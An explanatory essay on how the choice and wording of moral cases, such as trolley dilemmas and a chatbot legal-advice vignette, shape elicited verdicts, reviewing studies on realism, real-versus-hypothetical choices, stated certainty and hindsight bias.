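# How the Choice and Construction of Cases Shapes Moral Elicitation

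## How can a set of cases frame a moral question?

Case-based elicitation is a way to learn what people value by collecting their verdicts on particular situations instead of asking them to endorse general principles. A case, or vignette, is a short description of one situation for a respondent to judge. The organizer is the person or body that selects or writes the cases and uses the verdicts. Philosophers have long argued from cases, and psychologists borrowed the practice for experiments. AI projects now use it too. The Moral Machine, an online platform, asked the public whom a driverless car should spare, and OpenAI has asked members of the public to judge how its models should answer.

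Cases are appealing partly because people often reach a verdict more easily than they find a principle. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) observed that people have strong intuitions about certain conflicts of interest but struggle to see the principles behind them. In her example, most people would accept raising a country's level of education even if statistics predicted more suicides as a result, but would not accept killing mentally disabled people to aid cancer research.

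Cases may also produce agreement where principles do not. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) compares two ways of giving an AI system values. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. A word such as "fairness" on that list takes its meaning from the model's training data, and people who disagree about principles have to argue over the wording. With a case-based approach, they can agree on what the system should do with one request without agreeing on a theory. This is an argument for the case-based method, not a result, because Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024, before anyone had trained a model this way. Caputo has since begun working with the researchers who proposed the method.

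Respondents need details to judge a particular situation, and the organizer supplies them. In doing so, the organizer decides which questions come up, which facts respondents must accept and which answers they can give. These decisions form a hidden frame when the organizer does not present them to respondents as choices.

### The trolley cases

The best-known cases in moral philosophy came out of an argument about abortion. Foot was examining the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime,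 and a judge can stop them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases one death would save five people, yet people who say the driver should steer towards the one man are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent one. Foot's own explanation was that the driver must injure somebody whatever he does, whereas the judge would injure one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid.

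In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changed who makes the decision in Foot's case. In her version, known as Switch, the driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. The driver had to choose between killing one person and killing five, whereas the bystander chooses between killing one and letting five die. Foot's explanation would therefore forbid the bystander to turn the trolley, but Thomson thought the bystander may do so.

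Thomson then described the case that later writers call Footbridge, or Push. A trolley is heading for five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to shove a very large man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she had asked said that shoving him would be wrong, though this was an informal report with no count and no sample. Switch and Footbridge are both sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person is the only way to prevent greater harm to others.

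Neither the side-track case nor the footbridge case is very puzzling alone. A teacher writing in Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020) recalls asking class after class for a show of hands on turning the trolley and never finding more than two or three students against it. The teacher remarks that nobody would think there was a problem if that were all. The puzzle arises from Thomson's choice to compare this case with the footbridge case, which the article traces to a 1976 paper of hers.

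### Four decisions

The organizer of any elicitation makes four decisions that can frame the question: which cases to include, what to stipulate in each, which answers to allow, and how to order and group the cases. A request to a chatbot shows how these decisions work.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out to build a collection of cases that could guide an AI system asked for legal advice. One case comes from the owner of an online mobile game company with millions of players. The games are free, and the company earns money from small purchases, advertising and selling user data. It notes the data sales in its terms of service. The owner wants a legal strategy. Suppose an organizer turns this into a case about a plan that is legal but harmful to players, and drafts it twice. In both drafts, the owner says the company wants help selling more data within the law.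 In one, the owner also explains that the terms of service disclose the data sales and that the income keeps the games free. In the other, the owner explains instead that many of the players are fifteen and that few of them ever open the terms of service.

Both drafts use neutral wording and could describe the same company on the same day. But mentioning that the sale is disclosed and pays for a free game encourages readers to conclude that the chatbot should help, while mentioning the fifteen-year-olds encourages them to conclude that it should not.

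The drafts differ in their stipulations, the facts that respondents must take as given. Both stipulate that the plan is lawful, which rules out objections to its legality. Feng and colleagues have some evidence on which facts matter here. They held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who named several facts about the game company that would affect which answers they found appropriate. These included the involvement of minors, where the company operates, the kind of data, what the advertisers collect and the language of the terms. An organizer can fix, vary or omit any of these facts.

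Philosophers openly construct cases to control which answers are available. Foot retells an old story about a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. The obvious thing is to sit down and wait until he grows thin, she writes, "but philosophers have arranged that floodwaters should be rising within the cave." The flood rules out waiting, and a stick of dynamite gives the explorers the terrible option of blowing him up.

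An organizer can also remove an answer without changing the story, simply by not offering it. Feng and colleagues had crowd workers rate five replies to each case from 1 to 5 on how appropriate they were and how likely they were to harm the workers or others. The replies were a content-policy warning, a refusal that directs the user to a professional, a general answer, a specific answer citing facts, and a follow-up question. For the game company, the sample follow-up question was whether the game was meant mainly for children. A worker who thinks the right reply depends on the players' ages can give that question a high score. If the organizer had offered only "help" and "refuse", the same worker would have had to guess the ages and pick one. In that format, called a forced choice, respondents can't reject the organizer's options or add their own.

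Even the list of five omits some replies, such as one in which the chatbot drafts the strategy and also argues against selling the data. The team based its templates on the styles of answer it had seen from OpenAI's models, so workers were choosing among kinds of reply that chatbots already gave.

The organizer first has to choose which cases to include. These cases stand for the target population of cases, which is all the situations the organizer wants the verdicts to cover. For a legal chatbot, that might be every legal question its users will ask. Feng and colleagues began with 33 cases, many of them from a Reddit forum where people seek legal advice, and the people who post there may not have the same problems as the people who would use the chatbot. Such a mismatch can greatly affect the result. If the set includes several businesses that want to exploit their customers by selling their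 data, but no tenant facing eviction, the public's dislike of data sales may be mistaken for a dislike of legal advice from machines.

Lastly, the other cases in a set can affect how a respondent reads each one. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to write variations of the game company's request. In one the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in another they share it with the company. A respondent who read these three in a row could reasonably conclude that the advertisers' conduct was the point at issue, since only that changes. The company's own sale of data, which is the same in all three, would get less attention. The team assigned cases to workers at random, which keeps any one sequence from dominating the results but doesn't make up for cases missing from the set.

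### Why respondents miss the frame

Loaded wording is easier to detect than a missing case because it is on the page. If the organizer had called the game company's owner greedy, a respondent could object to the word, and a critic could rewrite the sentence and see whether the verdicts changed. A careful reader may also notice what stipulations and answer lists exclude, such as the chance to shout a warning in Switch. When the organizer leaves out a whole case, the respondent has nothing to object to. Every case in the set may be fairly written, and reading each one more closely will not reveal what is missing.

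In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, the philosopher Kahane (2015) describes an early and influential set of sacrificial dilemmas from psychology. It included some bad items, such as one about whether to murder an annoying architect, which no moral theory would permit. To avoid such items, later researchers sorted the dilemmas by how much respondents disagreed and recommended studying only the "high conflict" ones. This excluded the architect case but also Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients, because almost nobody thinks the surgeon may do it.

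Yet Transplant is about as clear a test as exists of whether people will kill one to save five. Respondents in a study that follows the rule see only dilemmas that divide opinion, and they cannot know that a rule selected those dilemmas. Someone who reads only the results could easily conclude that people are split over sacrificing one for the many, even though the original set included Transplant, a sacrifice that hardly anyone accepts. The researchers had a sensible reason for their filter and no apparent wish to slant the results, so choosing cases in good faith does little to prevent this misreading.

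Political scientists call a similar power agenda control. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, studied how the American constitutional convention of 1787 chose a method for electing the president. In July the delegates preferred election by the national legislature to election by special electors, seven states to four. In August John Rutledge, a supporter of legislative election, moved that the two houses vote together in a joint ballot. His motion passed, but it turned a question about the presidency into one about the power of the large states, and the amended plan then only tied with election by electors. The deadlock sent the matter to a committee, which invented the electoral college. Riker judged that legislative election would probably have survived without the motion.

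Survey respondents are in a weaker position than those delegates, who heard each motion and could speak against it or move another. Respondents cannot object to the cases or propose others, and they usually do not know that someone set an agenda by choosing the cases.

### A poor measure or the wrong question

Critics of moral cases often confuse two complaints that need different remedies. One is that a case is a poor measure of what people think. Kahane discusses dilemmas in which the sacrifice would save the decision-maker's own life along with the lives of strangers. A respondent who approves may care about saving more people or may just want to survive, and the verdict does not show which. The organizer can fix this by rewriting the case so that the decision-maker is in no danger.

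The other complaint is that the case is built around the wrong question, which a cleaner case would not fix. Many psychologists have treated approval of a sacrifice as a sign of utilitarian thinking, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. Kahane objects that ordinary morality also gives weight to the number of people affected and allows exceptions to rules in an emergency. A person can approve of turning the trolley, put family far ahead of strangers in everyday life, and not be a utilitarian at all. The study may have recorded this person's verdict on an emergency perfectly, but the researchers wanted to know about a whole moral outlook.

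Foot and Thomson did not design the trolley cases to reveal that outlook. Kahane points out that they assumed utilitarianism was false and used the cases to work out which differences between killings matter. The pairing of Switch and Footbridge works well for that purpose, whether or not it also works as a personality test. So whether an organizer has used a case to ask the wrong question depends on what the organizer means to do with the answer.

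Adding missing details to a case can improve measurement but make the question worse. Feng and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases, which lack key details, may make weak precedents for an AI system to follow. They are right about measurement, since a respondent who pictures adult players and one who pictures children are not judging the same request. But the game company's owner gave no ages in the original message, and a chatbot that receives such a message has to answer, or ask, without knowing them. An organizer who fills in the ages will get firmer verdicts, but will no longer be asking what the chatbot should do when it doesn't know the ages.

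## Do verdicts on trolley problems carry over to ordinary moral life?

Ecological validity is the degree to which verdicts on test cases carry over to situations people actually face. Foot and Thomson hardly needed it for their arguments about principles, but the psychologists who adopted trolley cases wanted to explain moral judgement in general. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 behavioural science publications since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported new experiments with them. They worried that researchers were building a theory of how people respond to one odd kind of story and mistaking it for a theory of morality.

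### Do people take the cases seriously?

Bauman and colleagues distinguished three kinds of realism. An experiment has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble things that happen to them, and psychological realism if it engages the same mental processes as the situations it is meant to represent. They thought trolley problems did poorly on all three and ran a small survey on each.

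The first survey measured whether people find trolley problems funny. Philosophers often make these stories comic on purpose. Foot imagines her cave explorers protesting that they didn't want to kill the stuck man, "only to blow him into small pieces." Bauman and colleagues had noticed that their students laughed at Footbridge but grew uncomfortable when the subject was child labour or drone strikes. They gave 84 undergraduates either Switch or Footbridge to read, and 63% of those who read Footbridge found it at least a little funny, compared with 33% for Switch. The worry is that people who are amused by a death have distanced themselves from it and may not weigh it as they would a real one.

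This evidence is indirect, because the survey did not test whether a grimmer version would have changed anyone's verdict. Footbridge readers judged the sacrifice more wrong than Switch readers did, even though they were more amused. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average wrongness rating was 3.3 for Footbridge and 1.4 for Switch.

In the second survey, 223 online workers rated the realism of five scenarios on a seven-point scale. Footbridge averaged 3.5 and Switch 3.9. The Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife, averaged 4.8. Moral psychologists had relied on Heinz for almost two decades before they turned to trolleys, so by this measure they moved to less realistic cases.

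Two scenarios about public controversies, gay marriage and abortion, scored 6.4 and 6.5. But in these, respondents judged whether two men should be able to marry and whether a young woman should be able to end her pregnancy. They knew both questions from politics and did not have to imagine a strange emergency to answer them. Bauman and colleagues offered the two scenarios only as reference points, and the scores are weak evidence for anything more.

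The low realism of trolley problems may matter because many respondents don't accept the story. Students doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, or ask why the workers can't step off the track, and such disbelief can change their verdicts.

Psychological realism matters most and is the hardest to check. Bauman and colleagues tested for it using an earlier finding that people with a strong moral conviction are uncomfortable having someone who disagrees with it as a friend, neighbour or colleague. In class, though, nobody shunned a student who would push the man off the footbridge, and the others were mostly curious. The researchers then asked 48 online workers how closely their verdicts on Switch and Footbridge related to their core moral values, and how comfortable they would be with somebody of the opposite opinion in roles such as roommate, doctor or their children's teacher. In the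 sample as a whole, conviction was not significantly related to comfort. Among people who found the cases more realistic, however, those with stronger convictions were less comfortable with someone who disagreed.

If this holds up, people don't have their full moral reactions to cases they don't believe. But the sample was small, and the effect for Switch was barely statistically significant. The realism score also included questions about whether the case was funny, so the survey can't separate disbelief from amusement.

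An artificial case can still be useful for studying moral judgment. Bauman and colleagues accept that a laboratory task can be as odd as the researcher likes, provided it engages the process under study. Geneticists can learn about people from fruit flies because DNA works in basically the same way in both, but fruit flies wouldn't help someone studying human bones. Kahane thinks the lack of realism is partly an advantage, because far-fetched cases can separate moral considerations that occur together in real situations.

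Trolley problems are now too familiar to have another supposed advantage of strange cases, which is that people come to them without a prepared answer. When Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology undergraduates, 64% already knew Switch, although their instructors had not discussed it.

Bauman and colleagues would study the same trade-off between harm to some and benefit to others in decisions that people really make. Engineers weigh a product's dangers against its benefits, managers choose whom to lay off, hospital administrators ration scarce treatment, and wildlife managers sometimes harm one species to protect another.

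### Willingness to harm and concern for others

Kahane objects to treating approval of a sacrifice as utilitarian thinking, and his objection would apply even to a believable hospital case. He argues that if people who would push the man were trying to maximize welfare, they should also be willing to sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one, and he doubts that more than a handful are. Most of those who would push also appear to think the sacrifice is merely permissible, whereas a utilitarian would think it required. He also cites studies in which verdicts depended on whether the people involved were compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, which an impartial judge would ignore.

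In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save others also show concern for everyone's good elsewhere, as they should if that concern explains their approval. In the first study, 194 American online workers judged four dilemmas about killing someone at close quarters, including Footbridge. They filled in questionnaires on empathy and on psychopathic traits, such as having no concern for life's losers. They also rated how acceptable they found six kinds of misconduct at work, including an underpaid executive padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year.

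The people who endorsed more of the sacrifices scored higher on psychopathic traits, with a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also tended to score lower on empathy, but that correlation was weaker (−0.14) and fell just short of significance. They were more lenient about misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). Such misconduct doesn't save lives, so a general indifference to moral rules explains this pattern better than a wish to do the most good.

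Kahane and colleagues saw a gap in that argument, because a sincere utilitarian might also take a relaxed view of conventional rules about property or fairness. So they looked for more distinctive signs of impartial concern, such as how much of an unexpected bonus participants would give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world, and how far participants identified with humanity as a whole. People who approved of sacrifices showed no more of this concern than others, and less on some measures. The researchers wondered whether including callous respondents had obscured a link among everyone else, but they found none when they controlled for antisocial tendencies.

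These studies don't show that everyone who would push the man is callous, since a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers. But they do undermine inferences from someone's verdict on Footbridge to how much they care for strangers.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper from the same research group, treats willingness to harm and impartial concern as two separate dimensions. It cites research on people who gave a kidney to a stranger, an extreme form of altruism. These donors were better than other people at recognizing fear in a face and had more empathic concern, whereas psychopathy goes with poor recognition of fear and little empathic concern. Respondents to a standard sacrificial dilemma decide whether to sacrifice somebody else, so their answers don't show whether they would, like these donors, make a sacrifice themselves to help a stranger.

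### From written answers to real choices

Researchers have also asked whether people act as their verdicts suggest. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had 208 students rate ten hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas online and complete several personality questionnaires. One to two weeks later, they invited each student to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told the student that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the background.

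Students were told beforehand that the experiment was not about obedience and that they could leave at any point with full course credit. One left, and 192 completed the task. The machine never delivered a shock, and another experimenter told the students so immediately afterwards.

Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button. In this hypothetical version, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, while 16% of the students who faced the cages did so.

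On average, the students at the cages were 55% certain that no shock would come, though only 12 were completely certain. Most were still very uncomfortable, and the average discomfort rating was 5.3 out of 7. The results were much the same when Bostyn and colleagues left out the sceptics.

Students who approved more strongly of sacrifices in the ten written dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the imaginary mouse scenario (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation). Among students who made the choice in front of the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, too close to 1 to count as evidence of a link. None of the personality measures predicted the real choice either. Students with stronger psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifices in the written dilemmas, as Kahane and colleagues had found, but they were not detectably more or less likely to press the button.

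Students who had approved more strongly of sacrifices in their written answers did report less doubt and discomfort about the real decision, and those of them who pressed the button pressed it sooner.

The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than it looks. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede that finding a significant link in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. When critics tested the difference itself, it was not significant, though the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Timing may also have contributed to the contrast. The students who imagined the mice did so straight after the ten dilemmas, when they could easily keep their answers consistent, while the others had waited at least a week.

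Neither problem affects the drop from 34% to 16%, and virtual reality studies have also found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for several when the dilemma is more lifelike. But *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) contrasts the mouse result with an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, which had the opposite result. Participants could click a switch to make one child in a Ugandan orphanage lose a meal instead of five other children. In the hypothetical version, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants predicted that they would click. When the meals were real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked.

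Bostyn and Roets reply that these meals existed only because of the experiment, and that the loss would happen weeks later on another continent. Taking away a donated meal may well feel different from causing pain in the same room. Organizers still have no simple correction to apply, because real stakes made people more willing to intervene in one experiment and less willing in the other.

Bostyn and colleagues had ruled out human recipients for the mouse experiment because people who agree to be shocked are not the involuntary victims a trolley case requires. A later study did use humans, who were confederates working with the experimenters. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early version of the paper, describes 438 participants who could let two confederates receive a painful shock or shock a third one instead, so the harm was minor but real. According to a researcher's account in Psyche, *What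 a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants had answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten.

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later version, reports that this time the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices, though only moderately. More than twice as many participants faced the real choice as in the mouse experiment, and the choice involved people rather than mice. The study therefore weakens the 2018 claim by Bostyn and colleagues that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior," but it doesn't justify treating a written verdict as a forecast of what someone will do.

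### Conflicts that trolley sets leave out

Participants in the human study faced the choice twice, and about a third changed their answer the second time. Their main reason was to spread the harm more evenly among the people who might be shocked. Others had different reasons, such as wanting to avoid responsibility or believing that suffering together is different from suffering alone. A trolley problem has no second round, so respondents who care about taking turns can't show it.

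Trolley sets leave out much of everyday morality. The philosopher Guy Crain objects to the trolley method even within philosophy. PsyPost's *Three problems with using the trolley dilemma in moral philosophy* summarizes his argument that the method makes moral decisions unrealistically simple, neglects their variety and can mislead people about what moral agency and moral reasoning involve. Its emphasis on dramatic choices about who will live omits kindness, personal sacrifice and civic duty.

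Foot could answer that she needed only a few clean cases to challenge a principle, because a counterexample doesn't have to be typical. Crain's complaint about neglected variety is stronger against anyone who treats a set of trolley cases as a sample of moral life.

Kahane would begin with simpler judgements than trolley problems call for, such as that a malicious lie or bullying is wrong, and only later ask when people allow exceptions. He also points to conflicts about partiality, which don't arise in standard trolley problems, where the people at risk are all strangers. In ordinary life, people have to decide how much they may keep for themselves when others need help, and when looking after their own family becomes nepotism.

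Defenders of the dilemmas can reply that the same conflict occurs in ordinary life. Bostyn and Roets suggest that every white lie is a trolley-style decision, because the liar does something normally wrong for a greater good. If they are right, people who accept the sacrifice in Footbridge should be more willing to accept a useful lie.

Kahane and colleagues report that an earlier study of theirs found no correlation between verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas and verdicts on cases where doing the most good meant lying to someone or overriding a person's autonomy. This is more direct evidence about carry-over than any rating of realism, because it compares verdicts across kinds of conflict. It suggests that people don't give consequences the same weight against every moral rule. They may hold firmly to the rule against killing and loosely to the rule against lying, or the reverse.

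### Processes, conduct and public verdicts

Plunkett and Greene (2019) argue in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* that the mouse experiment rests on a misunderstanding of what the dilemmas are for. Researchers mostly use them to study why the same people respond differently to different cases, such as Switch and Footbridge. Comparing these responses can reveal something about how people reach moral judgements, even if neither verdict predicts what a particular person would do.

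The psychologist Paul Conway takes a similar line in his exchange with Kahane, *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. He accepts that the dilemmas don't sort ordinary people into utilitarians and deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. But he defends the dilemmas as a way to study the processes behind moral judgement. Kahane replies that the dilemmas we care about extend far beyond trolleys.

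The defence is reasonable, but experiments on real choices can still provide evidence about theories of psychological process. According to one influential theory, emotion pushes people towards refusing a sacrifice and deliberation pushes them towards accepting it. Bostyn and colleagues note that this theory seems to predict more refusals when people face live animals, since the scene should arouse more emotion, but they found fewer. Differences between the tasks might explain the discrepancy, but a defender can't dismiss the result just because it concerns conduct.

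The process defence is also little help to an organizer who collects public verdicts, because the organizer usually wants to act on the verdicts themselves. A psychologist, by contrast, can learn from the gap between Switch and Footbridge without caring which verdict is right.

Another reply is that few people will ever have to choose who is harmed in an emergency, but almost everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets agree that it is worth knowing how people think about hypothetical dilemmas, partly because this thinking affects how they see each other's moral character. Organizers of moral elicitation often need to know how people judge such choices. For example, someone who asks the public how a driverless car should behave wants to know what people would accept from the car, not what they would do at the wheel.

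The gap between verdicts and behaviour matters less for moral elicitation. Bostyn and colleagues did not ask the students at the cages whether pressing the button was morally right, so the students may not have acted on their moral views. Even if conduct and considered verdicts do differ, an organizer would need a reason to prefer what someone does under a 20-second timer to what they think after reflection.

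The missing correlation with lying is a harder problem. An organizer may want to know when a chatbot should deceive a user for the user's own good, or whether it should help an employee hide a padded expense claim. The public's verdicts on Footbridge, even if sincere, are a poor guide to either question, and adding ten more sacrificial dilemmas wouldn't help much. Bauman and colleagues recommend testing a response across different types of case, which for this organizer would mean asking about deception and expense claims directly.

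## What happens when a case says the outcome is certain?

In Footbridge, we are told for certain that the large man's body will stop the trolley, that the five workmen will die if he stays on the bridge, and that nothing else can save them. Nobody standing on a real bridge could know any of this. A bystander might share the doubts that students raise about the story and also ask who caused the danger. If the railway had skipped a brake inspection, or the workmen had ignored an order to stay off the line, some people would think that affected who should bear the risk.

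Organizers stipulate certainty to remove these doubts, so that every respondent judges the same exchange of one life for five. But respondents can keep their doubts without saying so, and organizers will then misread their verdicts.

### How doubt changes the arithmetic

Suppose pushing the man is certain to kill him and has probability p of saving the five. The expected net saving is 5p − 1 lives. In Footbridge, p is 1 by stipulation, which gives a saving of four lives. At p = 0.2 the saving is zero, and below that pushing kills more people than it saves on average.

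A respondent who puts p at 0.15 expects pushing to lose a quarter of a life on balance (5 × 0.15 − 1 = −0.25). This respondent may refuse to push because they want to minimize deaths, but researchers will usually score the refusal as deontological, meaning that it follows a rule against killing. Shou and Song (2017) make the general point in *Decisions in moral dilemmas* that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may also refuse to kill when killing has the lower expected value.

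Smaller doubts can combine to have the same effect. If the workmen have only a probability q of dying when nobody intervenes, and q is independent of p, the expected saving is 5pq − 1 lives. For someone who puts both p and q at 0.4, that is −0.2, although neither doubt alone would make it negative.

The case for pushing also depends on whether the workmen could be saved another way. If pushing one person to their death has a 60% chance of saving five workmen who would otherwise die, it saves a net two lives on average. If shouting has an even chance of making all five jump clear, it saves 2.5 lives on average and kills nobody.

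### What respondents believe about the outcomes

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, measured these private estimates. They gave 84 online workers 18 common dilemmas, each adjusted so that killing one person would save five. The workers chose the option they thought morally better. They then estimated how likely the five were to survive and the one to die if they chose to kill, and how likely the five were to die and the one to survive if they didn't.

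Respondents read that the one person "will" die and the five "will" survive, yet only 13.6% of the estimates gave the five a 100% chance of surviving after a killing. Respondents were more willing to believe in the harm, and 37.8% of the estimates treated the one person's death as certain.

Respondents' belief in the stated outcome also varied between cases. On average, they put the five people's chance of survival at 84% if someone diverted the train in Switch, but at 69% if someone pushed the man in Footbridge. They chose to sacrifice one person 55% of the time in Switch and 24% of the time in Footbridge. Doubts about whether a push would work may explain some of the difference in their choices.

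Across all 18 dilemmas, respondents chose killing more often when they thought it more likely to save the five, or thought the five more likely to die without it. To check whether respondents had chosen first and then picked probabilities to justify the choice, Shou and colleagues repeated four dilemmas with an attractive third option, such as a ventilation lock-down that would stop toxic fumes from spreading through a hospital. Respondents with this option had no reason to defend either of the original two, but their estimates did not change significantly.

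Doubt about the stated outcome probably doesn't explain most refusals to push. On respondents' average estimates for Footbridge, pushing raises the five people's chance of survival from 25.5% to 68.5%, an expected gain of 2.15 lives. It raises the man's chance of death from about 13% to 86%, an expected loss of 0.73. The net saving is about 1.4 lives rather than the stated four, yet most respondents refused. Some may have expected pushing to lose more lives than it saved, which the averages wouldn't show. But Shou and colleagues also compared respondents' choices with their own estimates, and some didn't choose the option that would save more lives by those estimates.

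In a second study, 272 people judged eight of the dilemmas. About half read that the outcomes "will" happen, and the rest read that each had a "100% chance". Approval of the sacrifice was higher with the second wording, at 43% rather than 36% in Footbridge, 82% rather than 78% in Switch and 81% rather than 71% in a case about an overloaded lifeboat. An organizer could easily have treated the two wordings as equivalent. People often use "will" for things they expect but aren't certain of. The percentages may also have prompted respondents to think more in terms of calculation, as Shou and colleagues note.

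Telling participants that an outcome is certain doesn't ensure that they treat it as certain. *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 968 participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result. Participants substituted their own estimates of how likely the result was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments.

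Respondents who disbelieve a story may rarely say so. Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem* describes a 2009 paper in which about 5% of subjects in one study and 12% in another chose a statement saying they couldn't take the description seriously. An organizer who dropped only those people would keep many others who found the story acceptable but didn't believe all of it.

*When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) reports two experiments in which a total of 417 participants judged plausible or implausible versions of moral dilemmas. The actions and stated consequences were the same in both versions, but the implausible versions drew more deontological judgments.

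The paper offers two possible reasons. Readers who doubt the consequences may see less benefit in the sacrifice, as in the arithmetic above. Or readers may resist a contrived story because it seems to force them into a choice. On either explanation, an organizer who adds strange details to rule out every alternative may cause more people to refuse, and then count those refusals as support for a rule against killing.

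### Judging after the event

An organizer can also introduce certainty by telling respondents how things turned out. *Moral Hindsight* (Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, 2017) tested the effect with six dilemmas based on real situations. In one, a government considers growing genetically modified corn that could prevent a famine but might cause allergies and destroy the food chain of some animals. Others involved a vaccination campaign, breast cancer screening and building a dam.

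Each of 671 online participants judged one dilemma. Some read only about the plan and its possible side effects, and 31% of them judged the plan morally impermissible. The others also learned that the government or expert had gone ahead, and whether the side effects had occurred. The plan was judged impermissible by 43% of those told that the side effects had occurred and 19% of those told that they had not. The decision-maker had the same information in all three versions.

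Fleischhut and colleagues also asked participants how likely the side effects had been, and told those who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't. Knowing the outcome still affected their estimates. The average was 46% among participants who didn't know the outcome, 61% among those who knew it was bad, and 29% among those who knew it was good.

Hindsight changed moral verdicts only among the 274 participants who said that weighing costs against benefits was their most important reason. The other 397 changed their estimates of probability but not their verdicts. An organizer who reveals the outcome may therefore change the balance of opinion between people who reason in different ways, even if nobody's principles have changed.

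The cause of the result is still partly unclear. Participants may have adjusted their estimates to fit their verdicts, or assumed that a government or an expert should have foreseen what happened. One dilemma, about state credit for a failing company, did not follow the general pattern. Still, the result is a reason for caution when organizers take cases from accident reports. Such reports usually exist because something went wrong, and the outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

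### Can respondents convert certainty into risk?

An organizer who knows people's verdicts on cases where the outcome is certain might hope to predict their verdicts on risky cases by calculating expected deaths. If people accept killing one person to save five, they should also accept exposing 100 people to a 1% risk of death each to save the same five, because both result in one expected death. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond killing one to save five* (2023) with a story about a missile heading for an occupied house. Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will endanger people in a field below. Respondents rated their confidence that he should fire on a scale from −5 to 5.

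In one study, 616 people judged versions in which the rocket might kill the people in the field. As the chance of death rose, the number of people at risk fell, which kept the expected deaths in proportion. The probability made no significant difference to participants' judgments.

Another study, with 603 people, made the rocket's victims certain to die but varied the probability that the missile would hit the house. That probability mattered a great deal, although the expected number of lives saved also changed in proportion to it.

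| Stated probability | Average confidence when it applied to deaths from the rocket | Average confidence when it applied to the missile hitting the house |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 |

Respondents readily accepted a death that would certainly save a few people, but resisted a death that would remove a 1% risk from several hundred. Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that people would accept a sacrifice for about half as much expected good if the good was certain. So an organizer who stipulates that the victims will otherwise die is likely to get more approval for the sacrifice than the expected number of lives saved would produce on its own.

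An earlier experiment complicates the finding on harm. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,019 people. Some of them judged a plan that would save two people for certain but raise each of four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. The plan added one expected death among the bystanders (0.25 × 4), whatever their starting risk. Average confidence in the plan was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0% to 25%, but −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%.

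These results conflict only if people consider nothing but expected deaths. In the missile study, the people in the field started with no risk from the rocket, and fewer of them were exposed as the risk grew. The 2021 experiment always had four bystanders, and in some versions they were in serious danger before anyone acted. Respondents may have focused on the certain deaths of all four at the end of the story and overlooked that three deaths were already expected.

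The benefits showed the opposite pattern. When 2021 participants judged killing one person to cut eight people's risk by 25 points, the starting level of risk made no significant difference. But every version offered the same cut to the same number of people, whereas the missile study compared sparing a few people from certain death with removing a tiny risk from hundreds. Respondents may value a large change in one person's prospects more than many small changes that add up to the same number of lives.

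Shou and colleagues describe another departure from simple multiplication, which Shou and Song found in an earlier experiment. When the one person's death was certain, most participants who had first chosen to kill changed their minds once the five were no longer certain to die. Some preferred a 50% chance of five deaths to one certain death, even though that chance amounts to 2.5 expected deaths.

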